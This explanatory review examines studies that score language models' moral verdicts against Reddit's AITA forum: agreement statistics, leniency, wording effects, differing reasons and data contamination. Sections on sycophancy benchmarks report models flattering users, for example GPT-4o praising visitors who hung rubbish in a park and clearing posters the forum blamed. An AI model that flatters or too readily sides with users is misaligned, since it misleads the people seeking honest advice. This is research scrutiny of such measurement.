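In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models choose one of the forum's five codes for each of 10,826 posts. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the models' answers and the verdicts in the top comments.

| Judge | NTA | YTA | Alpha with the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
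| Forum (top comment) | 76.4% | 17% | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 |

These models are all several generations old, but the table still helps in interpreting scores. A program that always answered NTA would match the forum on 76.4% of posts, yet its alpha would be about −0.1. GPT-4's alpha of 0.34 may be close to what one commenter could achieve, since Omar and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.38 among people's verdicts in Scruples. Even a perfect judge of community opinion would miss some labels, as the best attainable score for Scruples showed.

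The seven models also disagreed with each other. When more of them answered NTA to a story, a larger share of commenters had said the same. A tally of different models' answers can therefore give a rough idea of how divided the forum was, even when each model is mediocre at predicting the top comment.

### Lenient models or a harsh forum

Li and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models on 847 highly rated posts, leaving out ambiguous and contested cases. The models' majority verdict matched 90.1% of the forum's NTA verdicts but only 64.0% of its YTA verdicts. It cleared 155 posters whom the forum had blamed and blamed 38 whom the forum had cleared. If disagreements in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never occur.

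The gap between agreement on YTA and NTA verdicts varied by model. OpenAI's o4-mini matched 50.9% of YTA verdicts and 89.3% of NTA verdicts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 73.8% and 74.8%. Not all language models are lenient. In the older comparison by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed posters more often than the forum did.

Li and colleagues call the pattern a leniency bias in the models, but the same numbers would result if the models judged well and the forum blamed people too readily. Comparing the models' verdicts with the forum's can't establish which are right.

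Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed 200 online participants posts whose top comment had blamed the poster. The participants agreed with that verdict only 61.9% of the time. Even when a language model had also blamed the poster, 27% of their judgements cleared the poster. A model that answered like one of these participants would fail to blame the poster in about 38% of YTA cases, close to the 36% that Li and colleagues found.

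This doesn't show that the forum is harsh in general. The researchers chose posts with a YTA top comment, and some of those comments will have been unusually severe by chance. A new group of judges would look milder even if it were as strict as the forum. A fair test would also include NTA posts, to see whether new judges disagree with those verdicts just as often. The comparison with the 36% is also inexact, because it sets individual people's judgements against those of a majority of models.

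Better evidence of leniency comes from changing how the story is told while keeping its facts. Russo and colleagues compared models with near-unanimous commenters before and after the neutral retelling. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

| | Original post | Neutral retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% supported the poster | 0.12 | 0.12 |
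| Over 90% condemned the poster | above 0.35 | 0.14 |

The gap in the second row nearly disappeared after the retelling, which suggests that the original wording had made the models favour the poster. If the models were applying a milder standard than the forum, the gap should have remained. The main doubt is whether the retellings kept everything that mattered. Readers of both versions gave matching answers to 86% to 92% of questions about basic facts, such as who was involved and what they had done, but those questions might not reveal that a retelling had left out a good excuse. The result also covers only cases on which nearly everyone agreed.

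### The same verdict for different reasons

In one of the posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, a woman says her sister, who is young and has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. She told her sister to do it herself. The top comment condemned the poster because a lesson in confidence was not worth an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-3.5 also answered YTA, which the score counts as agreement, but its reason was that the poster lacked empathy, and it did not mention pregnancy.

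Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, studied how common this is. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part, and collected new labels and reasons from people and models. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items.

As with the certainty labels, it is fairer to compare the models with how often each person matched the majority than with how often pairs of people agreed. Pairs agreed on 88.1% of items, which may make the models seem to do as well as a person. With three annotators and two possible answers, that rate means that all three agreed on about 82% of items. Each person therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, though the majority includes their own vote.

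The paper's kappas, about 0.85 between the leading models and the majority and 0.755 among people, are not comparable either. With two possible answers and 88.9% agreement, kappa could hardly exceed 0.78. The 0.85 figure probably comes from pooling parts of ETHICS that use different answer labels, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

For the commonsense items, anyone who judged an action wrong could tick several of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The researchers compared the ticks using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of principles that two judges share by the number that at least one of them chose:

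*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose a person labels the silence in the cheating story wrong because it is harmful and untruthful, and a model labels it wrong because it is harmful and disrespectful. They share one of the three principles chosen between them, so the index is 0.33. The index ranges from 0, when they share no principles, to 1, when they choose the same ones.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
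|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason in justice items (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Models' reasons overlap with people's at 0.35, and two people's reasons overlap at only 0.42. Most of the difference is therefore normal human variety, and the 0.35 is not strong evidence that models reach human verdicts for inhuman reasons. The last column also includes four smaller open models, so it doesn't describe only the three leading ones. The leading models stand out most clearly in how much they resemble each other.

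The excuses in the deontology part give better evidence of a real difference. In one item, a driver says there is no need to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). A model that reacts to the theft rather than to its irrelevance to the toll might give a different verdict from people when an excuse is irrelevant but innocent.

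That prediction depends on a stated reason influencing the verdict, which Machidon and colleagues are careful not to claim. Their annotators also shared a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might have selected other principles.

The forum data suggest something similar. Russo and colleagues extracted the values behind each explanation from the models and the commenters, and found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of the commenters'. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a handful of models answering repeatedly could hardly be as varied as thousands of commenters.

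### How rewording changes a verdict

A score also depends on how the story and the question are worded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 forum dilemmas from early 2025 in 11 ways. Four models then judged every version. On a smaller set of texts, the researchers changed the instructions instead.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
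| Adding a hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Keeping the first person but removing the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, which usually holds standing instructions | 22.5% |
| Giving only the story, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. On average, three runs of the same prompt disagreed on 8.3% of dilemmas. At that rate, a single new run should depart from the usual verdict only about 3% to 6% of the time, so the 7.5% for trivial edits suggests that the edits had a small real effect. The paper concludes that they had no effect beyond noise, but it compares the 7.5% with the 8.3%, which makes the models look too stable.

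Removing the forum's language but keeping the story in the first person changed nearly as many verdicts as retelling it in the third person. Much of what the paper calls a point-of-view effect may therefore come from dropping phrases such as "AITA", which indicate whose standards to apply. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed to the effect. The paper says both that the instructions matched each format and that they were identical, and changing the instructions alone altered over 22% of verdicts on the smaller set.

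A poster's hint that he was blameless could lead models to blame him. One man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ended his post by asking whether he was at fault. Three of the four models answered that nobody was, but when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the question, three of the four blamed him. A human reader might also find him less sympathetic after that sentence, so this is not clearly a mistake.

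The tests of instructions used posts split equally among four verdicts, as GPT-4.1 had judged them. Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault are especially unstable and much rarer on the forum than in this sample, so the figures in the last three rows are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts. Still, when the prompt did not ask for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the poster alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of answers reached no verdict. A score from a multiple-choice prompt may therefore reveal little about the advice the same model gives in conversation.

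Translating a post can also change a model's verdict. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 condemned posters much less often when Li and colleagues gave them the same posts in Chinese, while Claude's verdicts were stable.

Even unrelated text can affect a model's moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) inserted short passages about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before asking for a judgement. The probabilities that models gave to each verdict shifted by an average of up to 48 percentage points for Norm Bank items and up to 28 for forum posts. Three of the four models were very small, and one of these, Gemma 3 4B, had the largest shift on the Norm Bank.

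### Flattery measured against the forum

Several studies use forum verdicts to measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. These studies need a way to identify users who deserve criticism, and a YTA verdict seems to provide one.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, the best-known test of this kind. It includes 2,000 YTA posts and 2,000 NTA posts, and uses the top comment on each as a "proxy for ground truth". In one YTA post, visitors to a park with no bins left their rubbish hanging from a tree, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. Eight models cleared the poster in an average of 42% of YTA cases (range 18% to 65%).

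How much of this is flattery depends on how often the forum is right. Suppose the poster really was in the wrong in a share *w* of YTA posts. If a model clears a share *f* of these posters and a share *c* of the innocent ones, the observed rate is

*wf* + (1 − *w*)*c*.

With an observed rate of 42% and *c* at 90%, the share of guilty posters whom the model clears would be:

| YTA posts in which the poster was really in the wrong | Guilty posters cleared |
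|---|---|
| 100% | 42% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 62% | 13% |

The last row uses 62% because Isley and colleagues' participants blamed the poster in that share of their judgements. This is a share of judgements, not of posts, so the row only illustrates how far the conclusion could change. Even when a model clears a guilty poster, it may have misunderstood the story rather than flattered the poster. Isley and colleagues similarly object that a model may differ from the top comment because it judges the case differently.

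Newer studies add a test that relies less on the forum. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from both sides, and counts how often a model tells both people they were not at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

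But a model can sometimes clear both people without contradicting itself, and the forum has a verdict for this, NAH. In the door case, a model could consistently tell the householder that closing the door was fine and the salesperson that knocking was fine. The test takes its pairs from NTA posts, but commenters who wrote NTA may not have meant to blame the other person. The test therefore still depends on the forum, although less than the 42% does.

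Comparisons between versions of one model are safer, because any mistakes in the labels are the same for both. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the small model SmolLM3 offered emotional validation on 4.7% of YTA posts at an intermediate stage of training and on 62.0% after training on example conversations. Even if the forum misjudged a third of the posters, that would not explain the rise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* likewise compares each model's chat interface with its programming interface on the same posts.

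Isley and colleagues test models without using the forum's verdict. They give a model the same conflict in the poster's words and in a neutral third-person version. The model scores 1 if it blames the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blames the poster less, and 0.5 if there is no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no tendency to side with the person telling the story. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. Individual verdicts may still have changed between versions, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

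The same paper questions measures of flattery based on tone. ELEPHANT also counts reassurance and indirect language as sycophantic. The researchers had a model rewrite the forum's top comments to be more considerate while still blaming the poster, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments scored higher for sycophancy than the originals, but participants rated them 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale. So a polite answer can count as flattery even when it agrees with the forum and the forum is right.

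A model's tone and verdict are partly linked, though. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score for siding with the poster rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it decide first and then soften the wording, the score stayed close to the original, at 0.48.

### Posts that were already in the training data

Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, including Reddit. If that text included a test post, a model may reproduce the verdict from memory. The risk is greatest for old and popular posts. Cheng and colleagues took their posts from existing collections, and Li and colleagues used highly rated posts dating back to 2018. ETHICS and the Norm Bank have been available for years, and the new labels that Machidon and colleagues collected for ETHICS don't make its items new to the models.

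Memorising the forum's verdicts would normally make a model agree with them more, so it can't easily explain why models cleared so many posters whom the forum had blamed. The gap between the models and the forum might be wider on posts the models hadn't seen. High agreement scores are more suspect, because they could reflect either good prediction or recall.

The simplest precaution is to test a model on posts written after its training data ends. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 for this reason, although not every developer had published its cut-off date. Such a test soon goes out of date. The early 2025 posts in the rewording study were probably new to the models it tested, but models released in late 2026 may well have been trained on them.

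Russo and colleagues used recent posts, retold them neutrally, and then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each text still resembled a post from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This filter removes texts that sound like the forum, but a model could still recognise the events in those that remain. These posts may also be unusual, which would make the results harder to apply to the forum as a whole.

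Making small changes to a scenario's meaning is a more direct check. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) first confirmed that ratings from models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini followed people's on 30 published moral scenarios, then altered the wording. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two almost equally. The models may have been relying on familiar text, or may have given too little weight to one word. Testing similar changes on newly written scenarios would help distinguish these explanations.

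A model trained on years of a forum's threads can learn what the forum tends to condemn and apply that to posts it has never seen. Its agreement with the forum's verdict on a new post is therefore evidence that it can predict the forum, but may not be independent evidence that the forum is right.
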